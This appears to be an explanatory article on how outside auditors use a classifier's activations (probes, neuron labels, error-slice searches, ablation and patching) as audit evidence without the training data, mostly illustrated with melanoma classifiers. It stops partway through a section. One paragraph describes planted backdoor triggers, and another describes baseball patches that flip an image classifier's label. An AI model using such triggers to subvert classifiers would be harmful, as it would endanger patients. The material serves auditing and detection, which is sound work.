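# Inspecting a neural classifier's activations as evidence in third-party audits without the training data

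## Classifiers, their failures, and what an auditor needs to show

A neural classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might sort photographs of skin lesions into melanoma and benign. Its developers collect labelled examples, called training data, and run a procedure that adjusts millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model's answers mostly match the labels. They don't write the classification rules themselves. To classify an input, the trained model computes layers of intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from one input to the next.

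Such classifiers can fail in ways that their average accuracy hides, which is one reason to audit them. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes internal auditors, who belong to the organisation under audit, from external auditors, whom it hires, and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Independence matters because a conflict of interest can compromise the information an audit produces (Diakopoulos, 2026, *Auditing AI Behavior*). But an outside auditor often receives the classifier without its training data, which stay with the owner, the organisation that built or runs the classifier. How far activations can make up for the missing data depends on the kind of failure and on what the auditor wants to show.

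### From photograph to diagnosis

A typical classifier given a photograph of a mole first shrinks it to 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 150,528 numbers. The first layer slides small filters across the picture, multiplies the values under each filter by the filter's weights, adds up the products and sets negative sums to zero. The results are that layer's activations, and many of them track simple things such as edges and patches of colour. Each later layer repeats the operation on the activations of the layer before it. In ResNet-50, a widely used image network, 2,048 activations remain just before the answer. They form a vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as a point in 2,048-dimensional space.

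The output layer multiplies each of those activations by a weight, then adds the products and a constant. The sum is the logit, the raw score for a class. With two classes and a single logit z, the formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the logit into a probability. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of −2 gives 0.12. A threshold then turns the probability into a decision. A clinic that considers a missed melanoma worse than a needless biopsy might flag everything above 0.2.

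Researchers often report effects in logits because probabilities bunch up near 0 and 1. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to increase pigmentation in artificial lesions, and the melanoma logit rose by an average of 3.12 across 15 classifiers. That rise multiplies the odds by about 23, which would raise a 10% probability of melanoma to 72%.

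### Measuring performance

Sensitivity, the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, and specificity, the share of benign lesions that it clears, both depend on the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion.

Suppose an auditor tests a classifier on two melanomas, which score 0.9 and 0.4, and three benign moles, which score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six ways to pair a melanoma with a mole. The melanoma at 0.9 outranks all three moles and the one at 0.4 outranks two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

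Adding 1 to all five logits doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. But at a threshold of 0.5, the number of false alarms rises from one to two, because the predicted probability for the mole at 0.3 rises to 0.54.

Surgical ink caused a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe to mistake more benign moles for melanomas. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) compared the classifier's performance on photographs of the same 130 lesions, 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas, with and without marks in gentian violet, a purple surgical ink. With the marks, the AUROC fell from 0.969 to 0.922 and specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%, as false alarms among the 107 moles rose from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped the ink out of the pictures, specificity rose to 97.2%.

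### Failure modes, and what the training data would reveal

A failure mode is a systematic pattern of error rather than a single mistake. An auditor of a classifier may look for at least five failure modes.

The purple ink is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the task is about. Doctors tend to mark lesions that already worry them, so ink and melanoma may well go together in clinical photographs. The researchers suggested this as the cause. An auditor with the classifier's training set of more than 120,000 images could count the inked pictures in each class. *CAMEO* (2026) also lists rulers, dark image corners and background skin tone as candidate shortcuts, and cites an experiment by Bissoto and colleagues in which a classifier trained on pictures with the lesion erased still beat a benchmark calibrated to dermatologists.

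The training data can also reveal candidates that an auditor might not think of. In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025) scored each recorded attribute of a dataset by how strongly it is associated with the diagnosis and how well a model can infer it from the image. In ISIC 2019, a public collection with 25,331 training images of skin lesions, the top three attributes were the year of collection and the original height and width of the image, probably because they indicate which camera or clinic the image came from. Resizing the images had not removed traces of their original dimensions. Drenkow and colleagues estimated that relying on such an attribute could lower a classifier's AUROC by about 0.2 in the worst case. They treat these results as hypotheses because the dataset alone can't show whether a model learned to use an attribute. An auditor would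 need the training data to produce this list of candidates.

A hidden subgroup is a coherent set of inputs with a high error rate that average accuracy conceals. For example, if a classifier errs on 20 of 50 patients with dark skin and on 30 of the other 950 patients, its accuracy is 95%, but it fails 40% of the smaller group. *CAMEO* notes that most collections of skin images are heavily skewed towards light skin. A count of the training images by skin type would help an auditor see where to look. Without that count, the auditor has to guess which groups are at risk and then find enough examples of each.

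Someone may also have put a fault in on purpose. A planted trigger, also known as a backdoor or trojan, is a pattern deliberately trained into a model so that its presence changes the output, such as a small yellow square that makes any lesion come out as benign. An auditor with the training data can search for pictures that carry an odd mark and a false label. An auditor without them is looking for an unknown pattern that ordinary test images will almost never contain. (The data are no help against an attacker who edited the weights directly.)

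A classifier can fail because the inputs it receives in use differ from those it was trained on, a problem called distribution shift. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues tested five dermatology classifiers on three datasets. All five did poorly on the only dataset known not to overlap with any of the classifiers' training data. DeGrave and colleagues could not isolate the cause, because that dataset also has more varied skin tones and rarer diseases, and may differ in other ways. Without the training data, an auditor has no baseline from which to measure a shift and cannot be sure that a test image is new to the classifier. Scores on images used in training overstate how well the classifier performs on new ones.

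Finally, a classifier can learn from wrong training labels. If a labeller mistook a harmless kind of spot for melanoma, the classifier learns the same mistake, and its wrong answers match the labels in a test set from that labeller. An auditor with the training images could send a sample to a pathologist or compare the labels with biopsy results. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, describe labelling errors as a particular problem in datasets from outside vendors, and add that developers often regard documenting their data as optional. Without the training data, an auditor can still find that the classifier disagrees with biopsies, but will struggle to tell whether bad labels or a shortcut caused the disagreement.

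### Levels of access

The classifier's owner decides how much of it an auditor can see. The names in the last column follow *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024).

| The auditor has | What this allows | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Submitting inputs and recording the answers | Black-box |
| Logits | Measuring changes in score too small to alter the answer | Grey-box |
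| Activations | Reading what each layer computes for a given input | Grey-box |
| Weights and gradients | Recomputing or altering any activation; finding which inputs and activations move a logit most | White-box |
| Training data and documents | Counting, inspecting and relabelling examples; reading how the owner collected them | Outside-the-box |

A gradient is the rate at which a logit changes when another number in the network changes slightly. The boundaries between the table's categories are not sharp. For example, simple algebra recovers the logit from a two-class model's exact probability, but not from the label "benign" alone. Casper and colleagues also class access as white-box in practice if the auditor can run any computation on the model but cannot copy its weights. An auditor who can inspect everything inside the network but has no training data has white-box access but not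 outside-the-box access. How much access an audit needs is disputed, though Cen and Alur agree with Diakopoulos that black-box access is the minimum.

Privacy and trade secrecy are the usual reasons for withholding data. Medical images are personal data, and Cen and Alur note that European regulators must limit their own handling of such data to what is necessary and proportionate. A company may also regard its dataset as its main advantage over competitors. The classifiers that DeGrave and colleagues audited included one trained partly on images that were never made public and two phone apps whose makers had not published their training procedures. Other developers refused to share even their weights, so the study excluded their classifiers.

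Sometimes the training data no longer exist. For financial audits, XRB's *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 500, Audit Evidence* (2026) warns that electronic records may be irretrievable after a certain period, and that the auditor may have to ask the organisation in advance to keep them.

### What counts as audit evidence

Financial auditing has long-settled terms for judging evidence, and they apply fairly well to classifiers. *AS 1105*, the audit evidence standard from the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, sets three tests.

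Relevance is how closely the evidence relates to the assertion under test. It depends on whether the procedure tests the assertion directly, when the procedure is performed, and whether the information is detailed enough. Average accuracy over all patients has little relevance to an assertion about patients with dark skin, as do last year's activations to a classifier that the owner has since retrained.

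The reliability of evidence depends on its nature and source. Under the PCAOB standard, evidence that the auditor obtains directly is generally more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence from the company alone. Activations that an auditor computes from the weights are therefore stronger evidence than a file of activations supplied by the owner. The auditor still has to check that the weights are those of the classifier in use.

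Sufficiency refers to the quantity of evidence. The ink study had only 23 melanomas, so its sensitivity of 95.7% on unmarked lesions had a wide 95% confidence interval, from 79% to 99.2%. An auditor needs more evidence where the risk is higher, but the PCAOB adds that more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality. Running a faulty test on more images therefore does not fix the evidence it produces.

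New Zealand's version of the international standard uses the same three tests and adds that a refusal can itself be evidence, as when managers decline to give a statement the auditor has asked for. By analogy, a refusal to share training data belongs in an audit report, although a refusal on grounds of patient privacy is weak evidence of any particular fault. In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed stricter international requirements for evaluating relevance and reliability, and its survey of people who use financial statements is open until December 15.

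### Four claims

An auditor who suspects some feature X, such as purple ink, might make any of four claims about it:

1. The model contains information about X.
2. The model uses X.
3. Using X causes errors.
4. The errors occur at rate r in use.

Each claim needs evidence that the one before it does not. The usual evidence for the first, that the activations contain information about X, is a probe, a small model trained to predict X from them. If the probe succeeds, the information is there, but it may be there only because X was visible in the image. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require, and the same thing happens in skin-cancer classifiers. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images free of a certain microscope artefact, then audited it with images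 in which they had added the artefact to many of the melanomas. The probe assigned the artefact up to 12% of the total importance across all the features and diagnoses tested. The classifier could not have learned to rely on an artefact that was absent from its training images. The probe's score reflected the correlation in the auditors' own images. This is a particular danger for outside auditors, who must always work with a reference set, the data they bring or generate in place of the withheld training data.

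To support the second claim, the auditor has to change X, keep everything else the same, and see whether the output changes. The ink study did this with the patients' skin. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) did it digitally. Directions in activation space that carried the labels "tattoo" and "purpura" turned out to track ink marks, which the researchers checked by adding purple and blue dots to pictures of plain skin. The auditor can also make the change inside the network. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from a language model's activations and measured the effect on its task. The hard part is keeping everything else the same. When Rahman and colleagues increased pigmentation in their generated lesions, a separate model that scored the images registered a bigger change in another feature, a blue-whitish veil, so the rise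 in the melanoma logit can't be attributed to pigmentation alone.

A classifier may be right to use a feature. All five classifiers in the audit by DeGrave and colleagues responded to dark pigmentation, as dermatologists do. To support the third claim, the auditor therefore needs true diagnoses in order to count the mistakes that appear with X and disappear without it. In the ink study, the ink added 41 false alarms but also corrected one error, by pushing the only melanoma the classifier had missed over the threshold.

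For the fourth claim, the auditor needs to know how often X occurs where the classifier is used. The false-alarm rate of 54.2% applies to a set of moles that all had ink on them. If 5% of the benign lesions at a clinic are inked, and the classifier otherwise behaves as it did in the study, the overall false-alarm rate is 0.95 × 15.9% + 0.05 × 54.2%, or 17.8%. If half are inked, it is 35%. The auditor cannot get the proportion of inked lesions from activations and has to take it from the clinic's records or a random sample of its images. A hand-picked set of suspicious cases is not enough, because under the PCAOB standard, results from specially selected items cannot be projected to the entire population.

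## How activations are read and altered

An auditor who has the weights can run any image through a classifier and record the activations of one layer as a vector, written h. Reading methods compare these vectors across many images. They can show that the model contains information about a feature X, such as ink, or that errors are more common where X is present. Altering methods change h and run the later layers on the result, which tests whether the model uses X. Neither kind of method measures how often the model makes errors in use.

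### Probes, class means and distances

To probe a skin-lesion classifier for ink, the auditor collects images with and without ink and records the activations h for each. The auditor then fits weights w and a constant b so that p = 1/(1 + e^−(w·h + b)) is close to 1 for inked images and close to 0 for the rest. This is called a linear probe because it uses a weighted sum of the activations, w·h, as the classifier's own output layer does.

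The auditor has to compute the probe's AUROC on images held back from the fitting, because with 2,048 activations and a few hundred images, a linear probe can almost always separate the images it was fitted to, even if the ink labels are random. A useful control is to fit the same probe to an untrained network of the same design. If the AUROC is just as high there, the ink is easy to read from almost any transformation of the picture, and the result is no evidence about what the classifier learned. Even a probe that scores higher than this control supports only the claim that the model contains information about ink.

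The difference of class means needs no fitting. The auditor averages h over the inked images and over the clean ones, then subtracts the clean mean from the inked mean to get d = μ₁ − μ₀. The score for a new image is d·h. This method works with fewer images than a probe does, and d describes how the activations differ when ink is present. It supports the same claim as a probe, but it ignores correlations between activations, so it usually separates the two groups less well.

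The Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual a vector is compared with a set of others:

D(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Here μ is the average vector, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each activation varies and how each pair varies together. Suppose a layer has only two activations, z₁ and z₂, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at an ordinary distance of 1.41 from the mean. Their Mahalanobis distances are 1.03 and 4.47. The second is larger because two activations that normally rise together rarely move in opposite directions.

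Auditors can use this distance to look for distribution shift by flagging inputs whose activations lie far from those of familiar images. Ideally μ and Σ come from the training data. If they come from a reference set, a large distance means only that the input is unlike the auditor's own images. The reference set also has to be large, because for 2,048 activations Σ has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and an auditor with fewer than 2,049 images cannot invert it without some correction.

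### A probe can read what the model barely uses

The same two activations can show why a successful probe is weak evidence that the classifier uses what the probe detects. Suppose ink raises the mean of z₁ by 1 and doesn't change the mean of z₂, so d = (1, 0). Suppose also that the activations follow a bell curve with the same variances and correlation with or without ink.

On its own, z₂ carries no information about ink. But it shares most of the random variation in z₁, so subtracting 0.9 × z₂ from z₁ cancels much of the noise. The best linear probe does this because its weights, Σ⁻¹d, are proportional to (1, −0.9). The remaining noise has a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, while the gap between the two means is still 1, so the groups are 1/√0.19 = 2.29 standard deviations apart. For bell curves of equal spread, this gives an AUROC of Φ(2.29/√2) = 0.95, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.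 The difference of means uses only z₁ and reaches 0.76.

Now suppose that the next layer of the classifier computes z₁ + z₂. Ink still raises this sum by 1 on average, but the variance of the sum is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, so its AUROC for ink is only 0.64. A step of length 1 along d moves the sum by 1, but a step of the same length along the probe direction, to the point (0.74, −0.67), moves it by only 0.07 because the changes in z₁ and z₂ nearly cancel. The model makes little use of the information about ink that the probe detects, so an auditor who reported the probe's 0.95 as a measure of how much the classifier relies on ink would greatly overstate that reliance.

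### Labelling neurons and picturing what excites them

A probe can only find a feature that the auditor has already thought of. To find others, the auditor can examine neurons one at a time and look for the inputs that raise each one's activation. A neuron is the unit that computes a single activation. An image network usually applies the same neuron at many positions in the picture, which produces a map of activations.

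Network Dissection labels neurons using pictures in which people have outlined objects, materials and colours. For each neuron, it sets a threshold that the activations exceed at only 0.5% of positions, then marks the regions above the threshold. For each concept, it divides the area where the marked and outlined regions overlap by the total area they cover, with both areas summed over all the pictures. It labels the neuron with the concept that has the highest ratio. An auditor of a medical classifier would need outlines of medical features, which are expensive to make.

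CLIP-Dissect avoids the need for the outlines by using CLIP, a separate model trained on captioned pictures from the web. CLIP turns images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a picture lies close to a caption that fits it. The auditor supplies unlabelled images and a list of candidate words, then records how strongly each image excites the neuron and how close the image lies to each word. The method labels the neuron with the word whose closeness to the images best tracks the neuron's activations. This suits an auditor without training data, but a feature missing from the word list can't become a label, and CLIP may match clinical terms to clinical images poorly.

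A person looking at the pictures that most excite a neuron can be unsure what they have in common. In an example from Singla, Nushi and colleagues' *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, the top pictures all contained sky, water and ground, and a heatmap of where the neuron was active highlighted the ground. For another neuron, the heatmaps highlighted a monkey's body, tail or face, depending on the picture. The researchers then altered the pictures to excite the neuron further, and the limbs and tail became more prominent.

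An auditor can also generate such pictures from random noise by computing the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to every pixel, moving the pixels slightly in that direction, and repeating. This requires the weights but no reference images. On ordinary classifiers, the results often look like noise to people. Singla and colleagues found them clearer for a robust model, one trained to classify images correctly despite small pixel changes meant to fool it, but few auditors will be given such a model.

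Activation atlases apply the same technique to combinations of neurons. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) fed a million images through InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each image. They projected the vectors onto a plane so that similar ones lay close together, drew a grid over the plane and averaged the vectors in each cell. For each average v, they synthesised a picture whose activations h point in the same direction as v, by maximising (h·v)ⁿ⁺¹/(‖h‖‖v‖)ⁿ. This is the dot product h·v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. They also estimated how much each cell supports each class by multiplying the cell's activations by the gradient of the class's logit.

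The atlas showed that a round, shiny, metallic shape the network used for "steam locomotive" also favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel", probably because the shape resembles an air tank. Another detector responded both to the red stitching on a baseball and to a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When the researchers pasted a small baseball onto a picture of a grey whale, the network's answer changed to "great white shark".

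Carter and colleagues tried ten such patches on 1,000 images each. The patches produced the intended wrong class about two times in five, and about half the time when the researchers chose the best corner and size. They also compared each patch with a square of random noise, to check that the patch wasn't just covering up part of the picture. These results support the claim that the model uses the feature, which the atlas alone could not show. The researchers warn that they picked their examples, that many class comparisons yield no working patch, and that they tested only one model.

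An atlas can only show activations that the sampled images produce, and the million images came from the classifier's training set, which an outside auditor doesn't have. If no picture in the auditor's reference set contains ink, the atlas has no region for ink. The method in *Cluster Paths* (Kroeger and Bindschaedler, 2025) has the same limitation, because it also uses the training data. It sorts the activations at several layers into groups and describes each image by the sequence of groups it passes through. Kroeger and Bindschaedler trained a network on images of cats that mostly had a red patch and dogs that mostly had a blue one. Of the 4,578 images that followed one sequence, 4,576 had a blue patch. They describe this result as a correlation rather than proof of cause.

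### How far one neuron carries one meaning

A label for a neuron is only useful if the neuron has one main meaning. Anthropic (2023) argued that many neurons don't, citing one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A popular explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to represent h as a few active features from a much larger list.

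Cammarata disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported that he now thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. He also retrained InceptionV1 with an improved architecture but the same size and training data, and found 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Counting positive and negative activations separately, he estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs. He does not yet understand another 2–4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing.

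Most of the other evidence also comes from language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what excites neurons and what neurons contribute to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron adds the name "John" both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when the question is who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what excites this neuron doesn't mention John. Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect also describe a neuron by what excites it, so they could miss a contribution of this kind in a classifier.

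*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, reports that most neurons in another language model have a single or dominant role, though some have several unrelated ones. Given a short description of a neuron, a second model could distinguish text that activates it from random text with 95% accuracy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) finds that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which weakens the case for training an autoencoder before reading activations.

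A model can be hard to read even when its individual neurons are readable, if too many of them matter at once. Tigges and colleagues zeroed the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on the rise in loss to 23 open language models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work.

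For image classifiers, the new evidence is mostly one researcher's judgement of one improved architecture. Cammarata says the original InceptionV1 design still produces messy deep layers when he retrains it. An auditor has to assess the classifier as it is, and cannot retrain a cleaner version without the training data. A single neuron's label is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses about a classifier, but each hypothesis needs to be tested.

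### Searching for regions of high error

If the auditor has images with true labels, the classifier's mistakes can guide the search for hidden subgroups. Spotlight, a method from d'Eon, Wright and colleagues, in *The Spotlight*, looks for a region of activation space where the loss is high. It gives image i a weight that falls with distance from a centre μ:

kᵢ = exp(−½ (hᵢ − μ)ᵀ τ (hᵢ − μ))

The matrix τ sets how fast the weight falls. The researchers mostly used the same rate in every direction, because more flexible shapes sometimes produced groups with no apparent meaning. Spotlight adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, Σkᵢlᵢ/Σkᵢ, where lᵢ is the loss on image i. The total weight must be at least S, because otherwise the search would select only the single worst image. The researchers set S at 2% of the number of images for vision models. To find another region, they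 reduce the loss of each image in proportion to its weight and run the search again.

Spotlight's first five searches on a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces found faces in profile, grey or discoloured pictures, young children, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces, although it had no labels for age or race. The images with the highest individual losses had no such common theme. The result for 6,000 chest X-rays was less clear. Spotlight found images with the letters L and R at the sides and images with very high contrast, but both were also easy to see among the images with the highest losses. The researchers had no training in radiology and said they may have missed the meaning of other groups.

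Domino, from Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, replaces the classifier's activations with vectors from an outside model such as CLIP. It assumes that each image belongs to one of several groups, S₁, S₂ and so on, and that each group has its own typical vectors z, true labels y and predictions ŷ. It then chooses the groups that make the data most likely, by maximising the sum over all images of

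log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) P(z | Sⱼ) [P(y | Sⱼ) P(ŷ | Sⱼ)]^γ

In Domino, a higher γ gives labels and predictions more weight relative to image similarity, so that images with the same kind of error fall into the same group. Domino then finds a phrase for each group by taking the group's average vector, subtracting the average for its most common class and looking for the text closest to the result. The auditor needs labelled images and the classifier's predictions, but not its activations.

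Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 cases with known faults, of which it found 36%. When they ran its search with different vectors on trained classifiers of everyday images, CLIP's vectors beat the classifier's own final-layer activations by nearly 15 percentage points, measured as the share of a group's top ten images that belonged to the true subgroup. The gap was much smaller when the fault was a shortcut, probably because a model that relies on a shortcut has to represent it. A classifier that does badly on a rare subgroup may never have learned to distinguish it, so the subgroup's members may not lie together in the classifier's activation space. Using vectors from outside the classifier has since become standard in this line of work, according to *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025).

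*A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extended Domino to chest X-rays as a tool for third-party auditors. The method combines the image with the radiologist's report and the technical data attached to the file. It describes a group of errors using words that appear more often in that group than among correctly classified images of the same class. In one test, the researchers corrupted some of the labels of frontal X-rays, and the method produced the word "portable". Portable machines take frontal views, so the word was a good clue, but only for someone who knows how hospitals take X-rays.

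The search can also mislead by picking out only the failures within a broader category. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) cites a finding by Johnson and colleagues that a model that does badly on a discovered group often does not do badly on the full set of images that fit the group's description. If a search returns a group that looks like "children", the auditor still has to collect a fresh sample of images of children and measure the error rate on it.

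### Barlow and the missing greenery

Barlow, the method of Singla and colleagues, describes failures with simple rules. It also takes its features from outside the audited classifier. The procedure is as follows:

1. Take labelled images and group them by true class, to study missed cases, or by predicted class, to study false alarms.
2. Run each image through a separate robust ResNet-50 and record its 2,048 final activations as features.
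3. Mark each image according to whether the audited classifier got it right.
4. Keep the 20 features that give the most information about whether the classifier was wrong.
5. Fit a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, to predict the errors. The tree asks at most three questions in a row.
6. Report each group of images at the end of a branch if its error rate and its share of all errors are high enough, and make pictures of the features so that a person can name them.

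A group's error rate (ER) is the fraction of its images that the classifier gets wrong, and its error coverage (EC) is the fraction of all errors that fall in the group. The base error rate (BER) is the error rate over the whole class. Singla and colleagues rank groups by ER × EC, which favours large groups with high error rates. The sum of this product over all the groups in a tree is the average leaf error rate, and the amount by which it exceeds BER measures how much of the failure the tree explains.

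The best-known example concerns ImageNet, a public collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 38.61% of the pictures of monasteries. Among those where a feature the researchers named "greenery" was below 0.1428, it misclassified 63.45%. The reported rise of 24.84 percentage points is the difference between these rates, so it compares the low-greenery pictures with all the monastery pictures, including the low-greenery ones.

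The gap between monasteries with and without greenery is wider, at 31.7 points. The pictures without greenery contain 35.43% of the errors, so they make up 0.3543 × 0.3861/0.6345 = 21.6% of the pictures. The other 78.4% contain the remaining errors and have an error rate of 31.8%, compared with 63.45% for those without greenery. Singla and colleagues (2020) list many more such rules in an appendix, and the same calculation gives the last column of this table.

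| True class | Rule | Error, whole class | Error, images that fit the rule | Error, other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | Little greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 31.8% |
| Tiger cat | No close-up of a face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 36.9% |
| Hog | No pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 11.5% |
| Purse | No buckle | 30.9% | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Maillot (swimsuit) | Much water | 65.9% | 75.6% | 58.9% |

These figures show that errors are correlated with a feature, but not that the feature caused them. A photo of a monastery without trees may also have been taken indoors or from an unusual angle, and either could explain the error. Because the features come from a different network, Singla and colleagues describe them as attributes of the data, which the audited model may not compute. Barlow therefore doesn't support claims that the model contains or uses information about greenery. To test whether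 the model uses this information, an auditor could remove the trees from pictures of monasteries and see whether its answers change.

Naming a feature is also a matter of judgement. In a survey of 1,200 features, most people who looked at the pictures found them fairly easy to describe, but their descriptions could differ widely. Descriptions of one feature tied to the great white shark included "structure", "triangle" and "Psychedelic colors". When 14 machine-learning practitioners tried Barlow on two classes each, all could describe the features for at least one class, and ten could do so for both. Some of the others had trouble with a feature that seemed to combine two things, such as sky and wires.

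Barlow needs a lot of labelled images, because the tree has to find patterns among the errors within one class. Singla and colleagues used ImageNet's training images, about 1,300 per class, since the validation set has only 50. At the monastery class's rates, 50 images would include about 19 errors, and only 11 would lack greenery. An outside auditor without the training images has to label a large reference set. The auditor should also hold some of it back for testing, because a rule chosen as the best of thousands of possible splits will tend to look stronger on the images used to choose it than on new ones.

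### Altering activations

Altering h requires more access than reading it, because the auditor must be able to run the rest of the network on the changed numbers. The three main methods are ablation, which removes something from h; activation patching, which replaces part of h with activations from another input; and adding a direction, which pushes h towards or away from a feature. Each needs a matched random control, a change of the same kind and size but unrelated to X, because almost any disturbance to a network changes its output somewhat. In the table, u is a direction of length 1, such as d divided by its length, and α is the size of the step.

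| Method | New activations, h′ | Matched random control |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | h − (h·u)u, which removes direction u; or set a neuron to zero or to its average | Remove a random direction, or a random neuron with a similar average activation |
| Activation patching | Copy some of the activations from another input | Copy the same number of activations from random neurons, or from an input that does not differ in X |
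| Adding a direction | h + αu | Add a random direction of the same length |

Photographs of the same moles with and without ink would be ideal for activation patching. The auditor runs the clean photograph, replaces a few of its activations in one layer with those from the inked photograph, and measures the melanoma logit. If the logit rises most of the way to its value for the inked photograph, the effect of the ink passes through those neurons. Replacing the whole layer would not show which neurons carry the effect, because in most image classifiers the later layers depend only on that layer, so the output would match the one for the inked photograph.

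In the two-activation example, a step of length 1 along d moves the next layer's sum, z₁ + z₂, by 1. A control step of the same length in a random direction moves it up or down by 0.90 on average, and half of all directions move it by at least 1. The model therefore responds no more to ink than to many arbitrary changes of the same size. The probe direction's effect, 0.07, is smaller than that of about 97% of random directions.

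The choice of direction also matters for ablation. Removing the probe direction lowers the sum's AUROC for ink only from 0.64 to 0.63, which might lead an auditor to conclude that the model ignores ink. But holding z₁ at its average lowers the AUROC to 0.5, so the model's slight use of ink does depend on z₁. In patching, copying both activations from a random inked image into a random clean one raises the sum by 1 on average but lowers it in 36% of pairs. An auditor who tried only one pair could easily get the sign wrong.

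In a real network, a random direction is a much weaker control. With 2,048 activations, a random step typically moves a logit about 1/45 as far as the most effective step of the same length, so many directions unrelated to X will move it further. A stricter control uses the difference between the activations of two random reference images, scaled to the same length, because such differences have the same correlations as real changes in h.

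Altered activations may also be unlike any that a real image produces, and the model's response to them may then be irrelevant to its behaviour in use. The Mahalanobis distance from the mean gives a rough check of how unusual an activation is. In the example, a step of length 1 from the mean ends at a distance of 2.29 along d and 3.16 along the probe direction. Setting a neuron to zero can also produce unrealistic activations if the neuron is rarely near zero, so many researchers prefer to set it to its average.

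Removing one neuron may change nothing if other neurons carry the same information and make up for the loss. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. An auditor who ablates one neuron and sees no change therefore has not shown that the model ignores the information that neuron carries.

With the right controls, all three methods can support the claim that the model uses X. To show that using X causes errors, the auditor also needs true labels. There is good evidence that ink causes false alarms if removing an ink direction corrects them on inked moles and leaves the answers on clean lesions unchanged, while removing random directions does neither. The ink direction must also be free of other features. If most of the inked images in the reference set are melanomas, the difference between inked and clean images will include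 the difference between melanomas and moles, and removing it will also damage the diagnosis. The auditor can reduce this problem by computing d separately for melanomas and benign moles, then averaging the two.

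## What can stand in for the missing training data

Without the training data, an auditor can collect other images, generate some, or examine the weights without any images. If the owner cooperates, the auditor may also obtain numbers computed from the training data, or a cryptographic proof about them, while the images stay with the owner.

### A reference set

Most methods for reading activations need images, so the usual substitute for the training data is a reference set. The auditor's findings then depend partly on which images the set contains. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used two reference sets to analyse the same classifier, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. The sets, ADE20k and Pascal, contain 19,733 and 10,103 images in which people have labelled the objects.

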